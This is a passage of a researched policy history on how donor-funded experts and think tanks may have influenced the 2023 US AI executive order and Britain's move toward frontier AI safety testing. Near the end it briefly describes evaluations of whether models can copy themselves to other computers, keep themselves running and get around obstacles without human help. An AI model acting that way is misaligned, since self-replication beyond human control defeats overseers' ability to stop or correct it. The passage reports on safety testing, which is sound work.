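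Christiano had little formal power in Britain. He sat on an advisory board of seven and was one of eight outside reviewers of *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit. Another reviewer was Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. *Frontier AI* stresses that the reviewers only supplied comments. An adviser without a vote can still matter a great deal if ministers or officials trust him more than the other advisers.

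### Selection and effect

Grants may have changed where these people worked, but there is little sign that they changed what these people believed. In each case the donor seems to have found someone already interested in AI. Congress had put Matheny on its AI commission before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy by 2017, so the funder may have taken some of its ideas from him. Blumenthal's fellow had worked at an AI company before Horizon funded anything.

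There is better evidence that funding changed where people worked. CSET brought Matheny and Buchanan together, and within about three years one had hired the other into the White House. Horizon paid for new posts in congressional offices, and the Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time. Some fellows might have reached Congress anyway through similar schemes run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but others would probably have stayed where they were.

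Defenders of these appointments say governments had hardly anyone else to choose from. Zwetsloot argued that offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that fellowships filled the gap until they did. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, Britain's science department had about 1,500 civil servants and only one researcher in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Hogarth later said the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to work for the government.

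The scarcity of experts is a reasonable defence against the charge of favouritism, but it also suggests the funders had more influence. If experts were scarce, a donor who had supported even a few of them for years could affect who was available when a minister needed one. The defence also depends on what counts as expertise. Deborah Raji at Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian at Brown, who both criticised Horizon in Politico, were experts on the harms of existing AI systems. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The shortage was worst in frontier model testing, and a government that had prioritised discrimination or privacy would have found more candidates.

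The taskforce's later appointments are on record, which makes it possible to ask who would otherwise have held Krueger's job. He worked with the taskforce for about six months from the summer of 2023 and helped to plan its research. If he had never received money from effective altruist donors, he might well have had a university post and the same opinions anyway, because he had trained under Bengio, and the taskforce might still have approached him.

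Even without Krueger, Gal was already coming from Oxford to direct research. When Krueger returned to academic work, Hogarth announced two new research directors in *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. Irving had spent years working on AI alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind, so his concerns overlapped with Krueger's. But he was hard to recruit. During the first round of hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit doubted that the government would ever attract someone like Irving.

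Without Krueger, the taskforce would probably have found someone with similar concerns, though perhaps too late to help plan the work it showed at the summit. His absence could hardly have prevented the summit, because the government had committed the £100 million in April and announced the summit in June, before he started.

This sort of exercise can understate the effect of funding because it removes only one person. Philanthropists had helped fund the field in which Krueger and Irving became known. Without that money, there might have been fewer possible replacements, or almost all of them might have been company employees. Nobody knows how much alignment research companies and universities would have funded on their own.

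### Ties that came later

Critics sometimes cite a connection without checking whether it existed when the decision was made. This has caused some confusion about Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company who can choose a growing share of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* traces the plan to investment documents from 2021, the year Matheny entered the White House, and names him among the first trustees without saying when he left. Politico dates his appointment to September 2023. According to a later Anthropic page, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

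These dates are consistent because Anthropic made the plan in 2021 and set up the trust under it later. Matheny was a trustee for about three months, starting 15 months after he left the White House. He held the seat when Biden signed the executive order, so it is relevant to RAND's advice on the order but not to his own time in government. RAND's spokesman said RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts of interest.

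Christiano was also one of the first trustees. He left in April 2024 to become the head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. (In his letter, Cruz wrongly described him as head of the whole institute.) In that post he could influence how the American government tested models, but he started more than five months after the order.

Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic is weaker evidence still. He championed the Bletchley summit as prime minister, but became a paid senior adviser to the company only in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the official body that vets such jobs, found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the role (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). Sunak told the committee that Anthropic had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he was giving the pay to charity. The committee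 still barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic until two years after he left office, because of how his access might look. He had never met the company one-to-one as prime minister. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did attend the meeting of AI company heads in May 2023, which is a better place to look for Anthropic's influence on Sunak's policy.

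## The US executive order: earlier proposals, the final text and accounts of the drafting

Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who had earlier worked in Biden's White House, testified to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed the executive order. His written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), recommended six actions against the dangers of advanced AI and synthetic DNA. A year later, Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a letter to RAND, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations".

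Cruz exaggerated. Two of the six are missing from the order, and most of the others are weaker there than in the testimony. But the order uses one of Alstott's figures, the threshold of 10^26 operations, and RAND acknowledges giving the White House recommendations. It is harder to tell whether the ideas began at RAND, or how much of the final wording its staff wrote.

### What sections 4.2 and 4.4 required

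Two parts of the order address the same subjects as Alstott's testimony. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register, concerned the largest models and the computers used to train them. It told the commerce secretary to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planning to train. Companies had to describe the training, say who owned and held the model's weights, explain how the weights were protected, and give the results of safety tests. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on testing. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had done for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

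Owners of very large computing clusters also had to tell the government where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

The commerce secretary could decide which models and clusters to include, but until then the order set its own thresholds. A model counted if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum throughout.

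Section 4.2 also required the commerce secretary to propose rules for cloud computing. American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a very large model, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities.

Section 4.4 dealt with the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Much of it concerned companies that make DNA to order, since someone with a dangerous design would still need the physical material. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework that would encourage these companies to screen the sequences and the people ordering them. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

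### Alstott's recommendations compared with the order

The table divides Alstott's first two recommendations into their parts, because the order treated those parts differently.

| Alstott's recommendation | What sections 4.2 and 4.4 did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced AI chips | Made owners report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second | Adopted, with a higher threshold |
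| 1. Require adequate cybersecurity at those clusters | Set no security standard for clusters | Absent |
| 1. Require know-your-customer checks on anyone running a very large computation | Planned reports and identity checks for foreign customers only | Weakened |
| 2. Set a threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models | Used the same figure until the commerce secretary chose another | Adopted, for a different duty |
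| 2. Make developers keep models secure during and after training | Made developers report what security they had | Weakened |
| 3. Require independent assessment before training, during it and before release | Made developers report their own test results | Absent |
| 4. Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing | Absent |
| 5. Require know-your-customer checks by sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines | Encouraged suppliers to screen customers | Weakened |
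| 6. Require screening of synthetic DNA longer than about 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening, backed by a condition on research funding, with no length given | Weakened |

Cruz could fairly say that five of the six recommendations have some counterpart in the order, if a company's report on its own tests counts as a very weak form of independent assessment. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and he wanted the government to be able to hold back a model until its developer had fixed the problems. Section 4.2 gave nobody that power. The safe harbour has no counterpart in these sections. The closest thing elsewhere in the order is a health department programme for collecting reports of clinical errors caused by AI.

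Even the items marked as adopted differ from what Alstott proposed. He defined a large cluster by its number of chips, whereas the order used operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the order's threshold only if each chip could perform 10^16 operations a second, well beyond Nvidia's leading chips in 2023. Many owners whom Alstott wanted to include therefore had nothing to report. He also proposed 10^26 as the threshold for requiring developers to protect their models, but the order used it as the threshold for requiring them to report.

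The limits of presidential power probably explain some of these differences. Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require the reports on models and clusters. For the cloud rules he used emergency powers against foreign hackers, which helps explain why those rules left out American customers. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create powers that a president lacks. The hearing record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that he knew this. He told senators that no part of government had clear authority over an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people, and that Congress would have to choose which part should have it. So the White House may have liked the idea of independent assessment but lacked the means to impose it. The order did ask the homeland security secretary to recommend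 ways of overseeing models that could help make weapons, including mandatory safety evaluations.

The order also contains related measures that Alstott did not mention in his testimony: a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download. Either other people supplied these ideas or RAND gave the White House advice that Alstott left out of his testimony.

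A comparison like this needs a control, because a long order will match almost anyone's list somewhere. In his March 2023 testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested eight actions, including watermarks for AI-generated text, privacy-preserving machine learning and part-time government jobs for private-sector experts. The order has provisions on watermarking, privacy technology and recruiting AI experts. But few people would credit RAND with the privacy section on that basis, since many others had asked for the same things.

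Dewey Murdick's testimony at the same Senate hearing provides a second control. Murdick, the director of CSET, appeared beside Alstott, and his think tank had received far more of Open Philanthropy's money than RAND had. His first priority was a system of voluntary and mandatory reports on harm from AI, but the order set up nothing of the kind apart from the programme for clinical errors. He also wanted stronger auditing, and the order did call for NIST guidance on how to audit AI systems. His mixed results suggest that a grant from Open Philanthropy did not by itself get a recommendation into the order. RAND's advice matched section 4 more closely, and the exact figure of 10^26 is harder to attribute to chance than a general interest in privacy or audits.

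### Earlier versions of the same ideas

Most of the ideas in the table were in circulation before September 2023, and several had a source inside the government.

The cloud rules have the clearest precedent in Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. That order aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American computers anonymously. Biden's order took its definitions of a foreign person and of cloud services from it, and extended its approach to foreign customers training large AI models and to the resellers who supplied them. The link to AI training was new, but a White House lawyer looking for a way to check on users of large computers would have found most of the legal mechanism already in place. RAND may have suggested no more than applying it to AI training, and someone else could have suggested that.

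Gene-synthesis screening is older still. The health department had offered suppliers voluntary guidance since 2010, and Biden's order told the science office to build on "existing United States Government guidance". At the September hearing all three witnesses supported screening in some form. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, said the current system regulates pathogens by listing them, but AI might help someone design one that is on no list. He wanted research into how suppliers could recognise a dangerous sequence that nobody had made before. The order asks for "ongoing identification" of risky sequences, which responds to much the same problem. Murdick thought information about pathogens was already so easy to find that screening DNA orders probably deserved higher priority than restricting chatbots.

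The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023 already included security for model weights and testing by outside parties before release. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's profile of Biden's deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, reports that in May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic to a meeting and told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document they could accept. The companies had their own reasons to promise security, since a thief could copy weights that had cost a fortune to train. The order's duty to report on security was a modest addition to what they had already promised.

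These commitments do not rule out RAND as an earlier source, because Alstott had circulated his licensing proposal in April. Even before that, on 8 March, Matheny told the Senate that it might treat the computing hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure and consider "requirements for tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes". He also raised the possibility of a regulatory framework for AI and asked for more spending on biosecurity. All of this resembles Alstott's later advice, but the two men's public proposals became far more specific between March and September. In March, Matheny gave no number of chips or operations and did not mention gene-synthesis screening.

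In his opening statement at Alstott's hearing, Senator Mitt Romney listed ideas he had already heard, including a new AI agency, a trial period before companies release a model, and tracking the most powerful chips. He did not say who had suggested them. By Alstott's account, congressional staff had seen his proposal in April, so Romney may have been repeating RAND ideas that Alstott had helped develop.

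The 10^26 threshold is the most distinctive match between the testimony and the order, but its origin is the least clear. Alstott's only explanation for the figure was that it was "several times larger than any AI system made before", and when he spoke at the hearing he gave that description without the number. The figure may well have circulated among researchers or officials before he wrote it down. Its precision does not prove much about who chose it, since 10^26 is the obvious round number for anyone who wants a threshold slightly above the largest existing models. A threshold at that level was also politically attractive because it applied to no model that a company had already trained.

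Still, the White House could have chosen a different threshold, such as the 10^25 that EU negotiators settled on a few weeks later. It could also have used a different measure, such as test results or the number of parameters in a model, which the order mentions in its definition. Politico's profile reports that in the summer of 2023 Biden asked his cabinet to study how to classify the power of new AI models, so officials were looking for a measure when RAND was ready to supply one. The shared figure makes it likely that Alstott and the people drafting section 4 were in contact, or were listening to the same experts.

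### Accounts of RAND's part in the drafting

The claim that RAND staff helped draft the order comes mainly from Brendan Bordelon of Politico, who reported it in mid-December 2023. According to Cruz's letter, Bordelon wrote that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Cruz did not name anyone who had seen the drafts.

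Bordelon's other main piece of evidence was a recording he had obtained of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's AI work. He discussed it in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview for Politico's newsletter a few days after the report. Some employees feared that RAND, having taken Open Philanthropy's money, had become a way of getting effective altruist ideas into policy. The interview does not name them or the person who supplied the recording. The employees' worries are evidence of disagreement inside RAND, but colleagues who dislike a project may not know exactly what it contributed to a White House document.

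Cruz wrote to Matheny, "You openly admitted that RAND assisted the White House in drafting" the order. He dated the admission to a few days before Biden signed the order and cited Bordelon's article. If the remark comes from the recording, "openly" is the wrong word, because Matheny would have been speaking to his own staff. The remark would also be better evidence than a later public statement, because Matheny did not yet have a controversy to respond to. However, a chief executive speaking to employees may well exaggerate their organisation's access.

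RAND has conceded some involvement. According to Cruz, a spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions, which Cruz saw as an attempt to play it down. The description can be true even if Bordelon is right about the drafts, because a think tank can send several pages of proposed wording as a recommendation, and officials can rewrite every line before the president signs. RAND has also said that funders do not influence its advice, but this does not address its role in the drafting.

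Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's Meselson Center for work on biological threats and new technologies, gave a fuller reply under his own name in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or had known about it. He denied that the centre's research had affected the security rules, and pointed out that the provisions on model weights had appeared in the July commitments, months before his report on the subject. He accepted that the centre might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order. He did not say which parts, but the centre had worked on DNA synthesis screening, among other subjects. Philanthropic gifts, including from Open Philanthropy, funded the centre.

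Nevo's denial covers only himself and his small centre, and Matheny and Alstott co-wrote the report on model weights. His point about the July commitments is stronger, because it doesn't depend on his word. He also objected to the suggestion that RAND had done anything improper, since it has advised policymakers for decades. Bordelon partly agreed, telling Schreckinger that it was not necessarily unusual for former officials to stay close to the White House, and that the ideological movement behind the money was the bigger issue.

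The September hearing does not fit very well with Bordelon's view that the money had produced an "echo chamber" in which think tanks all named existential risk as the main problem. Alstott wrote in his testimony that existing AI could already help people start a pandemic. Murdick, from another think tank with Open Philanthropy's backing, told the same senators that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them. He wanted people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction to find common ground. When the subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, asked Alstott about biological weapons, he was more careful than he had been in writing. He said RAND was still trying to measure the risk in an unfinished experiment that compared teams working with and without AI.

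The allegation that RAND did substantial drafting has only one known origin, Bordelon's Politico article and whoever spoke to him for it. The other press reports and Cruz's letter don't show that anyone else discovered RAND's role independently. VentureBeat's reporter wrote that she learned of it from Bordelon's article, the newsletter is an interview with Bordelon, and Cruz cited the article in his footnotes. Cruz's only other citation for the drafting claim is a question-and-answer piece that RAND published in March 2024. RAND has acknowledged making recommendations, which supports a milder version of the allegation. Cruz also added the comparison with Alstott's testimony, which anyone can repeat without relying on Politico.

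Cruz is less reliable elsewhere in the letter. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, though its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He listed Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nine months after Matheny had left it. He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company that was even considering developing an AI model, but the reporting duty applied only to models above a very high threshold. He wrote mainly about censorship and treated the safety tests in section 4 as a way to control speech. The tests named in that section concern weapons, software flaws and similar dangers, although one item, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, is vague enough to worry a critic.

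The letter's questions were more useful. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and identify everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). A full answer would show whether RAND sent the White House a page of ideas or most of section 4.2, but there seems to be no public reply.

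Former president Obama, like RAND, is an outsider credited with helping to draft the order. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), published by ABC News a few days after the signing, cites aides who knew about the work. Those aides were anonymous too. "Helped draft" can mean anything from a phone call to marking up the text, and many people can contribute to a long order.

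### Whether the testimony came before the draft

Biden signed the order on 30 October, 41 days after Alstott testified on 19 September. If officials first heard the six recommendations at the hearing, they had little time to use them. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden held a final review in the Oval Office on the Thursday before he signed, after months of meetings that included two cabinet meetings and two meetings of his science advisory council. Several departments also had to agree to the duties and deadlines the order would give them. Much of section 4 must therefore have existed in some form by mid-September.

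Alstott might instead have known what was in the draft and recommended similar measures to Congress, which could give them a firmer legal basis. He had worked in both of the White House offices most concerned with the subject. His written testimony does not mention a forthcoming order, but he could have had good reason to keep quiet about one.

The most likely explanation is that RAND was already advising the White House and that Alstott's testimony was a public version of the same advice. This would fit RAND's description of its work as initial recommendations. It would also explain why the testimony and the order cover the same unusual set of subjects, from computing clusters to synthetic DNA, but differ in many details. The White House could have adopted the parts it had the power to carry out, and Alstott could have kept arguing for the rest.

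If that is right, the table is an imperfect measure of RAND's influence. It may omit successful proposals that RAND made in private and Alstott did not repeat to the Senate. Or it may count as RAND's some measures that officials suggested to RAND while asking for its advice. Dated drafts from either side would show which happened.

### Bruce Reed and the rest of the order

Sections 4.2 and 4.4 fill fewer than five of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Accounts that begin with RAND barely cover the other pages, and the man who led the work describes influences unrelated to RAND.

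Bruce Reed had spent years criticising social media companies before he took charge of Biden's AI strategy. He had advised Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, and had helped to write California's 2018 privacy law. In the spring of 2023 he invited three people to the White House from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped to set up in 2018. Its best-known member, Tristan Harris, used to work on design ethics at Google. The visitors told Reed that new AI tools would soon find and exploit holes in computer code instantly, and could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. One participant, speaking anonymously to Politico, remembered Harris saying that society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media.

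Reed told Politico that the meeting hardened his belief that generative AI would shake American life, especially people's ability to tell what is real. That worry is reflected in section 4.5 of the order, which covers watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. Section 4.2 also covers software flaws, another danger the Center for Humane Technology raised. But the briefing came from an organisation Reed had helped to start and extended an argument about social media that he already accepted, so it reinforced his outlook rather than giving him a new one.

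The profile's account of Reed's importance draws on two interviews with him and on the memories of people who admire him. It appeared in the same week as the order, when he had good reason to explain the order in his own terms, and it doesn't mention RAND. Yet his authority over the process is well supported. He chaired a meeting on AI three times a week, and the national security adviser, the president's chief economic adviser and the head of the science office regularly attended. Through that meeting, concerns about weapons could reach the draft without help from any think tank. Politico reports that security officials were preoccupied with Russian and Chinese military uses of AI, which they feared might spread to smaller countries and terrorists. At a cabinet meeting that summer, someone asked ChatGPT for a bioweapon, and it refused.

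Much of the remaining text clearly draws on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022. Alondra Nelson, who led the office, worked on it under Reed's guidance. She recalled that Reed was particularly determined to stop algorithms from making discrimination worse. The 73-page document set out principles for automated systems that affect people's lives, with examples such as algorithms that unfairly decide who can get credit. It was less strict about the police, which alarmed campaigners against facial recognition.

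Biden's order names the Blueprint twice. The statement of principles cites it as a step on which the administration would build, and Section 10 turns some of its ideas into instructions for federal agencies. That section directs the budget office to issue guidance requiring minimum safeguards when agencies use AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include, where appropriate, an assessment of discriminatory effects, notice to the people affected and a chance to have a human reconsider the decision. The order states that these practices derive from the Blueprint and from NIST's framework for managing AI risks. It does not acknowledge RAND, but that is weak evidence against RAND's influence, because presidents normally cite government documents in their orders and seldom credit think tanks. The Blueprint's influence on part of the text is documented in the order itself,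 whereas the case for RAND's influence rests on similarities between its work and the order and on what people told reporters.

Very little in the order's sections on civil rights, workers and privacy resembles Alstott's testimony. The civil rights section called for a report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing, and for guidance on landlords' use of software to screen tenants. Federal contractors would receive guidance on discrimination in hiring, and state governments would have to consider how people could appeal when an algorithm wrongly refused them benefits. The labor secretary was to write principles on surveillance and job losses, consulting unions among other groups. The budget office was to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

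Advocates for these subjects also tried to influence the White House in 2023. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit with ties to the technology industry, told Politico late that summer she and her allies were working to keep attention on algorithmic bias. She evidently thought the administration might otherwise let newer worries about generative AI displace older ones. After the order was signed, she said they were "thrilled" and mentioned its instructions on housing.

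The two groups were competing for attention, but the White House could satisfy both by writing a longer order. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes another Politico article, which took the order's length (111 pages in the version it counted) as a sign that the White House wanted to cover up tension between rival factions. Reed gave a kinder account, saying that his job was "to lose sleep over both" present and future harms and that he thought Biden agreed with each side.

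However, page counts can also mislead in the other direction. Many of the instructions on civil rights and work were for an agency to write a report or guidance, and the order only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. The safeguards in section 10 were firmer, but they applied to the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 imposed a new duty on private companies, under a law the government could enforce. RAND probably contributed to a small part of the order, but that part mattered a great deal to the few companies able to train a model with 10^26 operations.

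## The UK's change of course: the order of events from March to November 2023

On 29 March 2023, seven months before Biden signed his executive order, the British government published a white paper on regulating AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which mentions existential risk in only one sentence. Ministers thought it "premature" to take specific action on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In November the same prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the Bletchley summit and set up an institute to test those models for dangerous capabilities.

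Sunak made the main decisions between late April and June. Several of the funded projects that critics cite came later, so they may explain how he carried out the policy but are less likely to explain why he adopted it.

| Date in 2023 | Event | People and organisations on record |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper on AI regulation | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary |
| 24 April | £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | Sunak and Donelan; Matt Clifford as adviser |
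| 24 May | Meeting on AI risks | Sunak; Chloe Smith, then technology secretary; heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety and its signatories |
| June | Summit announced; taskforce turns to safety research | Sunak; Ian Hogarth as taskforce chair |
| July | "Frontier AI Regulation" | Authors from GovAI, other research groups and AI companies |
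| 7 September | Taskforce renamed; first partners named | Hogarth; four partner organisations |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit and declaration; taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | 28 countries and the European Union |

### What the white paper already contained

Officials had given the largest models more thought than that sentence suggests. In a passage on language models, they proposed monitoring the computing power companies used for training, perhaps through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". They asked the public whether measuring compute might be a useful tool. Biden's order imposed a similar reporting duty that October.

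A footnote to the passage cites evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) gave to a government review of computing in 2022. Former civil servants set up this think tank in 2020. Its main funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Laurie Clarke's September 2023 Politico report, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The white paper also cites a 2021 proposal by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark for governments to monitor AI development. Whittlestone later led CLTR's work on AI policy, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Another footnote cites CSET on AI accidents.

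These citations are the earliest documented link between funded work and the British decisions of 2023. But they are only three of 179 footnotes, and the officials who cited CLTR on compute only asked for people's opinions.

People who worked on existential risk still thought they had gained something. In a response from CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, one researcher called the new wording "encouraging". The government had also raised the subject before. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the 2021 national AI strategy ended with a proposal for future work on catastrophic risks. In 2019, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators".

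### The taskforce and the company heads

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, gave the taskforce mainly economic aims. The taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities in AI and spread the technology through the economy, with pilots in public services expected within six months. Donelan said it would prioritise safety, but she presented safety as a way to give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt AI. Clifford, chair of the government research agency ARIA, was to advise ministers on the taskforce until they appointed its chair.

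Some politicians wanted the government to do more. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause when he argued in the Commons that companies should have to show their systems were safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee that played down superintelligent machines in 2018, now said the government's approach would amount to "toothless exhortation". In April, Hogarth, who was still a private investor, wrote in the Financial Times that the race to "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

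Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) names one other participant, Chloe Smith, and nobody from a think tank or foundation. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the company heads agreed to work with the taskforce. Sunak told them the UK was "well placed to lead" the international discussion of safeguards.

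According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three company heads also argued that the UK could lead an international summit, but the government's statement does not mention one. Their history relies on a later press report for this claim. The history also comes from GovAI, which has some reason to emphasise other people's influence because critics accuse GovAI of having too much. The Lords committee had already suggested a London summit on the ethics of AI in 2018.

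### The extinction statement and the decisions of June

Six days after the meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the three company heads who had met Sunak. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, also signed.

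Sunak responded that he was "looking very carefully" at such risks, and in June he announced the summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connects the statement to the summit, describing policymakers as "in a state of panic" when he announced it. Only timing supports that connection. The statement can't have introduced Sunak to existential risk, because he had already discussed it with the companies. It could have made the summit easier to justify, since newspapers were full of warnings about extinction.

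The statement's effect on the taskforce is better documented. Hogarth cited the statement in June, when he became chair and appealed for researchers to join him. The UK government now said that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". The taskforce's £100 million budget had not changed since April, but much of the money was now likely to go on a different kind of work.

In June, Clifford spoke at a conference of effective altruists in London and encouraged anyone who cared about AI safety to join the government or take a secondment there. He told them that most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk that nearly everyone in the room knew. A government spokesperson later said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". An anonymous AI safety researcher told Politico that effective altruists were "scrambling" to take part in the taskforce and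 the summit.

### The term "frontier AI"

In July Markus Anderljung of GovAI published "Frontier AI Regulation" with co-authors from CLTR, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. They defined frontier models as those that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Only a few companies could build the most capable models, because these needed more and more computing power. A government could therefore regulate those companies and leave everyone else alone. "Frontier AI Regulation" considered licensing as one way to do this.

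CLTR presented the paper at 10 Downing Street to Sunak's special advisers on AI and senior officials from the science department, according to a CLTR memo that Politico obtained. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft then used the word "frontier" in the name of a new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. On 7 September the government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it said the same month that the summit would focus on frontier AI.

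The Downing Street presentation is direct evidence that a partly funded paper reached policymakers, but it doesn't prove that they took the term "frontier" from it. The word is commonly used for the newest technology, and it had already appeared in the March white paper ("frontier researchers") and in the government's account of the May meeting ("next technological frontier"). The narrower meaning, models dangerous enough to need separate treatment, is more likely to have come from the paper or its authors. When the Frontier AI Taskforce announced its new name, it gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason.

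Employees of three AI companies helped write the paper, so it is hard to say whether the companies would have proposed the same idea without GovAI and CLTR. The companies had reasons to like it. Mhairi Aitken, who studies AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, told Politico that talk of frontier models was a way of suggesting "you need to have Big Tech in the room", because only those companies were building them. Other critics thought frontier regulation would concentrate power in a few companies.

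The government also adopted the term but not the licensing. In a speech at the Royal Society shortly before the summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano co-founded, had a team called ARC Evals that tested AI systems for catastrophic risks. By September 2023 it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation". Roughly, this is a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, keep itself running and get around obstacles without human help. Politico reported that the centre had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had also received $1.25 million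 from the FTX Foundation, and after the FTX exchange collapsed it promised to return the money.

On 7 September the taskforce, which Christiano advised, named ARC Evals as a partner to work with before the summit on risks "just beyond the frontier". The partnership is documented, but the claim that it led the AI Safety Institute to make loss of control a testing priority is only an inference. Many of the taskforce's other researchers also worried about loss of control, and some of them might have made it a priority without ARC's help.

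Other kinds of test originated elsewhere. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, was to study how frontier AI could affect cyber-attacks. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that work, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. With such people involved, the government would probably have tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks even if it had never heard of ARC.

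Testing whether a model could replicate itself was a more specialised interest. The taskforce went to a philanthropically funded group for these tests, but officials could also have learned of them from OpenAI or Anthropic, which had already used them. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before he founded ARC, so the tests are hard to attribute to either the companies or the donors alone.

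### A state body that tests models

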